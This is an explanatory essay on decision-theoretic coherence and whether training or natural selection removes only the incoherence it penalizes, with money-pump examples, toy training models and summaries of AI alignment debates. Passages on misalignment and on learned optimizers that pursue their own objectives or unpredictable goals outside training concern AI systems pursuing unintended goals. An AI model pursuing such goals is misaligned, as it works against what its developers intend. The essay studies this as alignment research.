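# Whether selection removes only the incoherence that training penalizes

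## What incoherence is and how selection acts on it

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as an animal, a person, a company or a computer program. An agent is incoherent when its choices don't all fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, or its beliefs don't all fit one consistent assignment of probabilities. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have long studied incoherence as a test of human rationality. AI safety researchers took up the subject because many predictions about advanced AI assume that it will be coherent, which needs justification.

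The usual reason to expect agents to be coherent is selection, meaning any process that keeps or strengthens what scores well, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network. Incoherent agents can lose things they value, so a process that favours high scores should remove incoherence. How much it removes is in dispute. One view is that selection repairs an inconsistency only if it hurt the agent's performance during evolution or training, and that the remaining inconsistencies show up when conditions change. The opposing view is that the most efficient way for an agent to do well across many varied tasks is to use a single general method, which will also be consistent in untested cases.

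### Inconsistent preferences and inconsistent beliefs

The simplest example of incoherent preferences is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking from best to worst can match all three preferences, because whichever option is ranked first, the person prefers another one to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, shows how circular preferences can lose an agent money in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A rider prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city she likes better than the one she is in. If she starts in Berkeley with $500, the first ride leaves her in San Francisco with $450, the second in San Jose with $400, and the third in Berkeley with $350. She is back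 where she began, $150 poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops her from going around again. A series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it started but poorer is called a money pump. The example works only if the rider consistently wants money, or something money buys, because otherwise the missing $150 is no loss to her.

Beliefs can fail in a similar way. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things together can never be more likely than either one alone. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance, but gives "rain, and the organisers call off the match" a 40% chance. If she trades at those odds, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if both things happen, and buy from her for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. These trades leave her 10 cents down, and she can't win it back whatever happens. If it stays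 dry, neither ticket pays. If it rains and the match is called off, she collects $1 and owes the bookmaker $1. If it rains and the match goes ahead, she owes $1 and collects nothing, so she loses $1.10 in total.

Real reasoners break the conjunction rule in subtler ways. Arbital describes an agent that must judge how likely a mathematical statement is to be true. The agent gives a low probability when asked about the statement alone, but a higher one when asked about the statement together with a lemma that helps prove it, because it then notices the proof. The agent never holds both probabilities at once, but an observer sees it rate the conjunction as more likely than the statement alone, with no new outside evidence. Any reasoner with limited computing power will sometimes do this, since perfect coherence would require working out every logical consequence in advance.

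In the standard formal account, a coherent agent maximizes expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines this as assigning each outcome a value and a probability under each available action, then taking the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences among gambles obey a few axioms. One of these axioms, transitivity, rules out cycles like the taxi rider's.

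*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that mathematics guarantees a loss for every departure from the axioms. AI safety writers often cite theorems to the effect that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that some other available strategy beats. According to the post, no such theorem exists. The taxi rider still loses her $150, but she loses it because of her particular cycle and the taxis on offer. Anyone who thinks that some other departure from the axioms leads to a loss has to show that it does.

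### What selection responds to

Neither evolution nor machine training checks an agent against axioms. What counts is how the agent scores in the situations it meets, averaged by how often it meets them:

average score = Σ (frequency of situation *s*) × (agent's score in *s*)

Suppose that a cycle costs an agent $150 whenever the full circuit of trades is on offer, and nothing otherwise. If the circuit is on offer in one situation in a thousand, the cycle lowers the agent's average score by 15 cents. If it is on offer in one in a million, the cycle lowers the average by only 0.015 cents. If the circuit never comes up, a variant of the agent without the cycle scores no better than the original, so selection does not favor the variant. An incoherence is penalized if it lowers the average score in this way.

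The formula has no term for consistency, so selection can favour incoherence as well as remove it. A rider who would always pay any price to be in San Jose is coherent, but if the score is money, she may well do worse than the rider with the cycle, and selection will then favour the incoherent one. Arbital makes the same point more optimistically, noting that circular taxi rides can be selected against without being targeted as irrational. If particular cases of them produced clear losses, a reward signal in machine training or a difference in fitness can remove them, provided that other things are equal and the repair takes a reasonable amount of computation. AI Impacts is more cautious, and points out that an agent can keep a feature of its preferences even if that feature leaves it open to exploitation.

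The training distribution is the set of situations a selection process draws on, along with how often each occurs. For a species, this is the ancestral environment, meaning the foods, predators, rivals and seasons its ancestors faced, with success measured roughly in surviving descendants. For a neural network, it is the data or tasks that developers train it on. The usual method, gradient-based training, runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each of its internal numbers would affect its score on that batch, and adjusts each number in the direction that improves the score. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, then usually train it on tasks where it scores by giving answers that people approve or that pass automatic checks.

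A situation is off-distribution if it was absent from the training distribution, or so rare there that it hardly affected the score. A supermarket is off-distribution for the human appetite, and a programming language invented next year is off-distribution for a model that finished training today. Most cases are less clear. Outsiders seldom know what text a large language model was trained on, so they often cannot tell whether a test question is new to it. Any claim that an inconsistency went unpenalized in training is uncertain for the same reason.

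### Coherence, success and unintended goals

An agent is coherent if its choices or beliefs are consistent with each other, but a coherent agent can still fail, because success depends on the agent's relation to the world. For example, a gambler who thinks a fair coin has a 90% chance of landing heads and a 10% chance of landing tails has consistent beliefs, but will go broke betting on them.

Someone can also be inconsistent and do well. Consider a traveller who picks the cheaper of two hotels unless their prices are within $10 of each other, in which case she picks the one with better reviews. Offered a plain hotel at $100 and a good one at $108, she takes the good one. Between the good one and an excellent one at $116, she takes the excellent one. But between the excellent one and the plain one, she takes the plain one because it is $16 cheaper, so her preferences form a cycle. The rule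 is fast and usually picks a decent room, and no hotel clerk will ever exploit the cycle by charging her a fee for each switch. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) claims more generally that useful rules of behaviour can imply incoherence, and adds that there is little evidence that such violations do people much harm.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) set out to measure the consistency and the accuracy of people's beliefs separately. They studied men deciding whether to take the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. The men's beliefs about the test's pros and cons did not explain whether they reported taking it, and Berg and colleagues concluded that consistency may matter little in decisions that reward accuracy. The finding supports the distinction between consistency and accuracy better than it supports that conclusion. If the men's beliefs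 did not drive the decision, inconsistency among those beliefs could not have done harm, so the study does not show how much harm inconsistency does when people act on their beliefs.

Incoherence is also different from the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. Fear, play, friendship and love presumably helped our ancestors to survive and raise children, but people value these things for themselves, and hardly anyone values spreading their own genes. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, an online essay, offers this as evidence about the kind of values that selection produces. It shows that creatures can want something other than what selection favored, but not that their preferences form a cycle. A person who ranks friendship above the number of her descendants in every choice she makes is coherent. AI researchers worry about the same gap, which they call misalignment, when a system pursues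 a goal other than the one its developers intended.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "incoherence". In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models fail by steadily doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into bias, the part due to its average behaviour, and variance, the part due to scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. On coding tasks, they scored each attempt 1 for every automatic check it passed and 0 for every one it failed. If a model fails a given check in all 30 runs, its average squared error on that check is 1, all of it from bias. If it passes in 15 runs, its error is 0.5, with 0.25 from squared bias and 0.25 from variance, so its error-incoherence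 is one half.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent as their reasoning got longer, in every setting they tried. Within one family of models, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or grew with size, though the trend was noisy. They expect the failures of more capable systems on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

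Those results concern 2025 models, and they do not measure whether preferences are consistent. A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A in each of 30 runs shows no variance, but its preferences are still cyclic. A coherent agent that is indifferent between two options may also choose differently from run to run. So the study measures how repeatable a model's errors are, and gives only indirect evidence about whether training has removed its incoherence.

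### The objection that any behaviour can be rationalized

All this assumes that we can recognize an incoherent agent. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that we can never tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is incoherent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs his argument before replying to it. In this argument, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches at random perfectly maximizes a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does, given the entire history of the world up to that moment, and 0 if it does anything else. The same kind of function can be defined for anything else that acts.

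The same defence works for the taxi rider, who may have wanted a tour of the Bay Area that ended at home and thought $150 a fair price for it. In Grace's everyday example, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back, but the airline has not money-pumped her. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what they can be about. If outcomes can be whole histories described in full detail, no two choices involve quite the same options, so no cycle can close. Richard Ngo examined the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and judged Shah broadly right. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used, though he stood by the general argument.

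Grace answers first that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas the practical question is what is likely. That some utility function fits the twitching creature does not make such creatures common. Her second answer is that an agent's coherence depends on what drives its behavior, not just on the behavior itself. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could make these choices coherent by supposing that the program loves saying yes to salespeople. But if the program is actually driven by wishes to have a gym membership, to have a better one and to save money, and it weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, then it is incoherent whatever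 preferences an observer could invent for it, and it has a reason to change. Grace also describes two parked cars that look alike from the street. The couple in one are enjoying each other's company. The couple in the other have a conflict to resolve, because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way.

The reply depends on our being able to say what an agent's preferences are apart from what it does, and Grace admits that this is unclear. She suggests that a preference is something inside the agent that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which brings behaviour back into the definition. She also does not claim that the pressure towards coherence is strong, and notes that people persist in giving incoherent answers to the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles. Her main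 case is an agent that inspects and reforms itself, and she mentions only briefly that the process that made the agent, or competition with other agents, might have a similar effect. An agent that inspects itself can find a conflict that has never affected its behaviour, whereas selection on scores can act on an internal conflict only when it changes what the agent does in a situation that counts towards the score.

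The practical way to test agents is to fix the outcomes first, so from here on, coherence means coherence over outcomes named in advance. If the outcomes are "which city the rider is in, and how much money she has", then her three rides reveal a cycle, and she cannot explain it away afterwards by saying that she likes round trips. An outcome can also span a period of time. Ngo's example is a writer who wants somebody to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. This is a sensible goal, though no single moment can show that it has been met, and the list can include "a reader every year" as long as it does so before the choices are made. The drawback of this convention is that a rider who really does love the drive will count as incoherent if the list leaves the drive out. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to give some reason to think that the agent does not care about what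 is missing from it.

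## The argument that selection repairs only what it penalizes

In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described two forces that make agents more rational. In a market, others can profit from an inconsistency in your preferences, for example by selling you bets that together are sure to lose, and your losses give you a reason to change. In nature, a species can exploit an irrational pattern in a competitor's behaviour, and natural selection then tends to remove the pattern. But he said both forces act only on behaviours "which competitors are currently exploiting". He expected an AI that rewrites itself to go further, since it could also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet.

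The word "currently" matters because a bank that quotes inconsistent prices for three currencies loses nothing until a trader notices and profits by trading around the loop. *AI prediction case study 5*, an online assessment of Omohundro's prediction, objects to it on these grounds, since an agent that others could exploit in theory may not suffer much exploitation in practice. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) says that an exploiter has to know about the agent's inconsistent preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs to get some. An exploiter who can't run a money pump can still lie, make threats or use better knowledge of the stock market. Bales concludes that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no value to an agent, and that improving its grasp of finance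 might protect it better than making its preferences consistent.

Omohundro's wording is too narrow in one respect, because an agent's inconsistency can cause it losses even when it has no competitors. The taxi rider loses her $150 even if every driver is honest and doesn't know that her preferences form a cycle. Bales grants that ordinary events can lead an agent into such losses, though he thinks this justifies only a limited immunity. So selection can act on any penalized incoherence, whether or not anyone exploits it.

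### Yudkowsky's thesis and its loophole

In an Arbital entry that Bales dates to 2015, Yudkowsky argues for a stronger conclusion than Omohundro's remark about markets and evolution would support. He considers everything that improves an agent, including natural selection, training, programmers' work and the agent's own reforms. If these together are strong and general enough to remove any behaviour that is clearly worse than an alternative that takes little computation to find, he argues, people should not be able to predict any particular incoherence in the agent. The agent could also foresee, with little computation, anything that a person can, and an inconsistency big enough for people to notice would do enough damage to be worth removing.

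The argument is weakest where it infers that a noticeable inconsistency is a damaging one. People can expose an inconsistency by asking a question that never came up in training, and it may be glaring even though it never harmed the agent. Yudkowsky concedes in general terms that some kind of pressure might be sufficient to produce a very capable agent and yet be sure to overlook one form of incoherence, which would leave a loophole in his argument. He adds that the agent would remove this incoherence unless its own efforts to improve itself also tolerated it. He also allows for inconsistencies that couldn't harm the agent in any situation, and so aren't worth even a tiny amount of computing to fix. These are much less of a worry than inconsistencies that were harmless only in training, which may do a lot of harm when conditions change.

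Yudkowsky's treatment of the Allais paradox shows that incoherent preferences can lead to a loss only in special circumstances. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the three outcomes ($0, $1 million and $5 million) makes both choices maximize expected utility. Suppose someone with these preferences holds the 10% chance of $1 million and pays a cent to swap it for the 9% chance of $5 million. A ten-sided die then decides whether she stays in the game. Nine times out of ten she is out and has lost a cent. One time out of ten she stays in and has a 90% chance of $5 million where she could have had a sure $1 million, so she pays another cent to swap back. On average, she ends up 1.1 cents worse off than if she had kept what she had. But she loses this money only if somebody sells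 her swaps at both moments. If she faces the two choices on separate days, nobody can collect the two cents.

### Situations that training left out

In 2019 Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, described a common way for incoherence to go unpenalized. No process, however powerful, can train or test an agent in every situation it might face, and some leave out many situations. An agent may therefore behave incoherently in situations very different from those it was optimized for, although Dai allowed that broad enough training might produce an agent that stays coherent even there. Bales cites Dai for the suggestion that an AI system might approximate an expected utility maximizer in environments similar to its training environment.

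Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier given a reason to expect rational behaviour in familiar conditions. She considered systems that learn from episodes, which are self-contained runs of a task that each end with a score. Training selects among policies, which are complete rules for what to do in every situation. Taylor argued that if a test episode resembles the training episodes, the trained policy should act in it like a rational agent trying to maximize its expected score. If it did not, a policy that did would score better on the test. Because the training episodes are so similar, that policy would also have scored better in training, and training would have selected it instead.

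This argument assumes that training finds the best available policy, but in practice it may find only a good one. It also assumes that the test episodes resemble the training episodes. If they differ in kind, the policy with the best training score may do badly on the test, and the proof by contradiction fails.

### The three-option example

In practice, training averages an agent's score over the situations it happens to sample. Two policies that act identically in all of those situations get the same training score, even if one is perfectly consistent in the situations that training missed and the other is full of cycles there. Selection based only on that score therefore doesn't favor either policy. This also holds in tasks with many steps, where an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, because two policies that take the same actions throughout also meet the same situations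 (if chance events turn out the same way).

A small example shows what happens when training samples a choice only some of the time. Three options, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. In each episode the agent chooses between two of them and receives the points for the one it takes. Training offers A–C with probability *e* and divides the other episodes equally between A–B and B–C. One policy always takes the option worth more. A second policy makes the same choices for A–B and B–C but takes C over A, so its preferences form a cycle. It gets 0 points instead of 2 in every A–C episode, which lowers its average score by 2*e* points per episode.

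| Probability of an A–C episode | Average score without the cycle | Average score with the cycle | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.5005 | 1.4985 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 1.35 | 0.2 |

When *e* is 0, nothing favours repair. When *e* is 0.001, repair gains 0.002 points per episode, and selection favours it only if it loses fewer points than that elsewhere. Suppose the agent is a small neural network that uses the same weights for all three pairs, and that correcting its A–C choice causes slightly more mistakes on B–C. Each mistake loses a point, and B–C comes up in just under half of all episodes. If the correction raises the B–C error rate by more than about 0.4 percentage points, the network scores higher with the cycle than without it.

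Repair can have other disadvantages. Bales points out that developers who work on an agent's consistency could have spent that effort improving it in other ways. He also notes that calculating exact expected utilities is intractable for an agent that distinguishes very many possible states of the world. The agent can distinguish fewer states to make the calculation manageable, but then it loses detail that might have been useful.

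The length of training matters as well. With *e* at 0.001, a run of 1,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of never offering the A–C choice, in which case the cycle incurs no penalty. Over 10,000 episodes, that chance falls below one in 20,000. But even in a long run, A–C choices are rare. If the network learns from batches of 100 episodes, about nine batches in ten contain no A–C choice, and the adjustments made after those batches could undo an earlier correction.

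### Measuring the gap between training and deployment

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a more general treatment of learning by trial and reward. They measure an agent's loss in each situation as the value of the best action minus the value of the action the agent takes. In the three-option example, the agent with the cycle has a loss of 2 on A–C and 0 on the other pairs. They average these losses over the situations sampled in training and compare the average with the expected loss in deployment, when people use the agent. They attribute part of the gap to differences between the training and deployment environments. The rest would remain even if the environments were the same, because the agent learned from a limited sample.

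Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit on the part that comes from a changed environment. The limit grows with the distance between the two environments, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The proof assumes that the value of what the agent does cannot change abruptly between similar situations, so the limit may not ensure coherence even in mildly unfamiliar cases. An agent that chooses correctly on A–B and B–C but loses 2 points on A–C may be the kind this assumption is meant to exclude. A weaker version of the assumption would cover that agent, but the resulting limit would be too loose to guarantee much.

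Qian and colleagues also trained small networks on two simulated tasks, driving a taxi and walking near a cliff edge. In training, the simulator replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one up to 70% of the time, but in deployment it never did. The more often the simulator had interfered in training, the larger the gap. This is consistent with changed conditions doing harm, but heavy interference also makes a task harder to learn, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't measure coherence directly, because they judge one action at a time, and an agent that consistently pursued the wrong thing would also have a large loss.

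### The weak claim and the strong claim

The claim that selection repairs only what it penalizes can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that selection guarantees nothing about an agent's coherence off-distribution. Two policies that agree on every sampled situation score the same, which is enough to prove the weak claim, provided that training leaves some situations out and that the learner could have ended up with either policy. The strong claim is that unpenalized incoherence will in fact persist. The tie does not support this prediction, because when A–C never comes up, the policy that takes C over A scores no better than the sensible one.

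What the agent does on A–C then depends on how it generalizes from the pairs it was trained on. Two simple learners illustrate this. The first is a table with a separate entry for each pair of options, and the entries start out random. Training on A–B and B–C corrects those two entries and leaves the A–C entry unchanged, so half of all such tables finish training with a cycle. Cycles become much more likely with more options. Ten options make 45 pairs, and if training covers only the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 36 entries keep their random values. The chance that all 36 fit the ranking is about one in 69 billion.

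The other learner stores one number for each option and takes the option with the higher number. Once training has taught it the nine neighbouring pairs, its ten numbers are in the right order, which also settles the other 36 pairs. This learner can't have a cycle at any stage of training, since numbers don't form cycles. Both learners get perfect training scores from the same episodes. The strong claim holds for almost every table of this kind but fails completely for the learner that stores numbers.

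So the strong claim about an animal or a neural network needs a further premise, that the learner generalizes in a way that leaves untested choices largely unchanged. This premise isn't obviously true or false. A neural network uses many of the same internal numbers for different cases, so correcting one choice usually affects others, but nothing forces it to store a single value for each outcome. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that researchers lack a concise, predictive theory of how small training updates produce large-scale behaviour. For now, the premise has to be tested on particular learners.

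Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Dai commit only to something like the weak claim. Omohundro's remark is about where the pressure falls, Yudkowsky describes a route by which an incoherent agent "might be produced", and Dai says that an agent may fail to behave coherently. Bales comes closer to the strong claim. He thinks the drawbacks of making an advanced AI fully immune to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, and that we should therefore not expect full immunity. But his argument depends on wider consistency requiring extra resources. The learner that stores one number for each option needs nothing extra to be consistent on the 36 pairs it never saw, and a separate rule for each pair would take more storage.

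Incoherence can also arise during training, although the word "persist" suggests that it was there beforehand. Selection doesn't preserve coherence in untested cases, just as it doesn't repair incoherence there. Suppose a network starts out taking A over C, and an adjustment meant to improve its A–B choice also flips its A–C choice. If A–C never comes up in training, the flip doesn't affect the score, so there is no pressure to reverse it.

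### Coherence without a test for it

Selection can break a cycle in an agent's preferences even if the agent never trades its way around it. Training in the three-option example scores single choices, not series of trades. If all three pairs come up often, it corrects the choice of C over A simply because C earns 0 points and A earns 2. The agent ends up with a consistent ranking because the points rank the options consistently.

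The Allais gambles work the same way if the score is the average amount of money won. A 90% chance of $5 million is worth $4.5 million on average, which is more than a sure $1 million. A 9% chance of $5 million is worth $450,000 on average, which is more than the $100,000 average of a 10% chance of $1 million. Training that often offers both choices will therefore push the agent towards the $5 million gamble each time, which makes its choices consistent even if nobody ever sells it a swap.

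This makes it harder to show that an inconsistency went unpenalized. One has to show that none of the separate choices that make up the inconsistency lowered the agent's score, not just that nobody ever ran a money pump on it. For the agent that takes C over A, this means checking how often training offered a choice between A and C, regardless of whether anyone ever offered the agent a full circuit of trades.

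### When the score rewards incoherence

Scoring each choice separately produces a consistent ranking only if the scores are consistent, and scores supplied by people may not be. Bales gives the example of a committee of three. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

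Suppose that X, Y and Z are three possible answers to a question, and that a language model gets a point whenever it picks the answer that most of the three raters prefer. A model that copies the majority on every pair gets every point and has cyclic preferences. A model with a consistent ranking has to go against the majority on at least one pair, so if the three pairs are equally common it can get at most two thirds of the points. Selection would therefore preserve an existing cycle and create one in a model that started without it, and more training would make the cycle more reliable.

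Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, even though companies face fierce competition and majority voting can produce cycles. He infers that the resulting exploitability either does companies little harm or comes with benefits that outweigh the harm, though he presents this as suggestive rather than conclusive.

Developers often add a step that would prevent this particular cycle. They use the raters' comparisons to fit a scoring model that gives each answer a single number, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If the raters are as evenly divided as Alice, Bob and Carol, the three answers get about the same score, and the language model learns no strong preference among them. But the scoring model scores answers to a particular question, and people can word the same decision differently. Suppose the raters approve of caution when a question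 describes a choice in terms of possible losses, and of boldness when it describes the same choice in terms of possible gains. A scoring model can fit both judgments without conflict between its scores, and the language model then scores best by recommending different actions for the same outcomes.

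## The argument that broad training makes general coherence the cheapest solution

People who expect broad training to produce coherent agents think learning to make choices is similar to learning to add. A pupil could memorize the answer to every exercise, but her list would grow with each new one. If she learns to carry digits instead, the method stays the same size however many exercises she does. She can also use it to add numbers that never appeared in her exercises, and her answers will agree with one another.

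The argument starts from the fact that many tasks share structure. Suppose a separate rule for each task takes up 50 units of a learner's storage, while a general solution, meaning one method that handles many tasks, takes up 1,000 units plus 10 for each task. Separate rules take up less storage for five tasks (250 units versus 1,050), but the general solution takes up less for 100 tasks (2,000 units versus 5,000).

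This saving matters only if something favours the smaller solution. A learner with limited capacity may not have room for 5,000 units. A learner with room to spare may still be biased towards simple functions, meaning that among the functions that fit its training examples, it tends to find one with a short description. Either way, it learns the general solution, which also applies to cases that were not in training. If that solution is consistent, the learner becomes consistent even where inconsistency never lowered its score. This is transfer, in which repairing a penalized incoherence also repairs an unpenalized one.

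The weakest step is the assumption that the general solution is consistent, because a method can be general and cheap and still produce cycles.

### Scores and tables for 100 options

A learner can store a score for each option or an answer for each pair of options. With the three options A, B and C, both methods take three numbers, so scores save nothing. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), so a table of answers needs 4,950 entries, while the other method needs only 100 scores. Each score takes more space than a table entry, because an entry is one bit (yes or no) and a score needs about seven bits to tell 100 options apart. The scores therefore take about 700 bits in all, a seventh of what the table takes.

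As in the ten-option example, the scores are also transitive by construction. Training can order them by offering only the 99 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, but it would have to offer nearly all of the 4,950 pairs to rule out cycles in the table.

How much storage a learner saves by scoring options instead of memorizing answers depends on task diversity, the number and variety of distinct tasks in training. Suppose training includes only 30 pairs, and no option appears in more than one of them. Memorizing the answers takes 30 entries, while scoring the options takes 60 numbers. A learner that stores as little as possible will memorize the 30 answers and do something arbitrary with other pairs, such as taking whichever option comes first in the question. If training includes thousands of overlapping pairs, scoring the options takes much less storage than memorizing the answers.

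### Cheap rules that still produce cycles

Now suppose the learner scores each option differently depending on how the question is worded. When the question mentions price, A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. When it mentions safety, A gets 1, B gets 2 and C gets 3. The learner takes A over B and B over C when the questions mention price, and C over A when the question mentions safety. If an outcome is defined only by which option the learner ends up with, its preferences form a cycle.

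For 100 options and two wordings, this learner stores 200 numbers. A table that distinguished the wordings would need 9,900 entries, so the context-dependent scores are also a compact general solution. A single set of 100 scores would be smaller still, but it earns full points only if the correct answers are the same under both wordings. The learner also needs storage to recognize that two differently worded questions are about the same outcome.

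The traveller who picks the cheaper of two hotels, or the better reviewed one if their prices are within $10 of each other, has an even more compact rule. She can look up the prices and reviews, so she only has to remember the figure of $10. Her rule covers all 4,950 pairs of 100 hotels, including pairs she has never seen, and it produces cycles. She could instead subtract some multiple of the price from the review score and take the hotel with the higher result. That rule also has one number to remember, and it never produces a cycle. Since the two rules need about the same storage, a preference for compact rules doesn't favour the consistent one. Selection favours whichever rule picks better hotels in training.

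So the argument works only if the general method that takes the fewest resources also assigns one value to each outcome, regardless of what else is on offer or how someone describes the outcome. Showing that general methods take few resources is not enough.

### Planning for many different goals

This premise is more plausible for tasks that take many steps. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an online essay, describes a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Each turn she chooses one of four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1, and her score depends only on her final number. To play well, she can keep a list of the best score she can reach from each number at each turn. The entries must be consistent with each other. From 23, for example, the four operations lead to 22, 23, 25 or 70, so the best score listed for 23 at turn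 five must equal the highest score listed for those four numbers at turn six.

That relation holds whichever final numbers earn points. Suppose a learner has to play under 50 different scoring schemes. It could store a separate list of about 1,000 values for each scheme, or about 50,000 values in total. Or it could store the four operations and a procedure for working out the values under any scheme. The procedure would still work for a 51st scheme, where the 50 lists may be no help. The lists can also contain errors when the learner builds them from experience. The essay points out that people learn to value things through chance events and what others tell them, so they can come to value something that doesn't serve their ultimate aims.

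The procedure saves storage but uses more computation, since it must examine up to 4,000 moves to fill in the values for a new game. In a 2019 discussion of how incoherence could survive, Wei Dai relayed the researcher Eric Drexler's suggestion that developers could keep AI systems safe by training them to use few computing resources. If computation is expensive, tolerating some incoherence can cost less than removing it. Dai doubted that this would last, because computing keeps getting cheaper and a developer who stopped economizing on it would gain an advantage over the others.

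Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a simple model of why varied tasks might favour a procedure of this kind. They call a trained system a learned optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by some objective of its own. Training has a total effort *P* to spend on *N* tasks, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Giving the system the ability to search with strength *x* uses up effort *f*(*x*), and the remaining effort goes into tuning its behaviour on each task separately. The effort that benefits each task is then

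*x* + (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N*

The search adds its full strength to every task, while the tuning is divided among them. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a search of strength 20 uses 500 of it. With 10 tasks, tuning alone gives each task 100, while search plus tuning gives each 20 + 50 = 70. With 100 tasks, tuning alone gives each task 10, while search plus tuning gives each 20 + 5 = 25.

Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. For example, it assumes that tuning the system for one task does nothing for the others. This favours search, but it is rarely true of a neural network. The model also doesn't require the search to pursue the same objective in every task. A system could plan with perfect consistency within each of the 100 tasks and still rank the same outcomes differently from one task to the next.

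### Coherent agents with unpredictable goals

Dai thought that broad enough training might produce an agent that explicitly maximizes expected utility even when conditions change. He warned that this agent's utility function might be very hard to predict outside the range of its training, and he considered humans a good example of this.

An agent can be coherent and unpredictable at once. Suppose the 100 options are split into two groups of 50, and training compares options only within a group. A learner with one score per option will get every comparison within each group right. But training gives it no information about how the groups compare with each other, so how it orders the other 2,500 pairs depends partly on the scores it happened to start with. It might rank the worst option in one group above the best in the other. But its choices will never form a cycle, so no test for cycles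 would reveal the problem.

Even if broad training removes incoherence everywhere, so that an agent pursues something consistently in new situations, what it pursues may depend on arbitrary details of how training began.

### The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how far abilities generalize beyond training. Yudkowsky used the example of a system that learns to drive red cars. He argued that the patterns gradient-based training or evolution produces for driving red cars will be very close to those needed for blue cars, even if the system never drives a blue one. He accepted that someone could in principle build a system that drove red cars but couldn't drive blue ones, but he thought the first system training produced that drove red cars well would probably be able to drive blue ones too.

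The colour of a car has nothing to do with steering or braking, so the example works best for cases that differ only in ways that don't matter to the task. It is less clear that an untested choice differs from the tested ones only in such ways. Ngo warned that people tend to lump different abilities together as long as they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. He said that someone who knew nothing about the separate parts of the brain for seeing and hearing would be more inclined to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

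Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect coherence in particular. Some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is to use overlapping patterns that work well together. He argued that many search methods will find such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem. To illustrate plans that don't work together, he described someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. She ends up an apple short, although no single trade need look foolish. He argued that training that penalizes such losses adjusts many small parts of an agent until they fit together, even if no part checks the whole. Similarly, each value in the number game has to agree with only a few others for the whole list to be right.

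But training penalizes the incoherence in this example, because the missing apple lowers the score. The example supports transfer only if the same adjustments also improve trades that training never offered. Yudkowsky also doubted that training would find patterns of this kind in transformers, the type of network behind the 2020 language model GPT-3, though he said he could be wrong. He thought GPT-3 worked by combining a huge number of memorized shallow patterns. So he was not predicting that language models would become coherent with longer training.

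Ngo replied with an example of an agent that stays coherent only for as long as training required it to. It has learned to run scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days, and it is very good at finding patterns in the results. If it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, much as GPT-3 lost coherence in long texts. Ngo thought long-term memory was a specific skill that the agent had no reason to acquire in training. For the same reason, he expected AI systems that mostly answer questions to lack many other traits useful for pursuing goals in the physical world.

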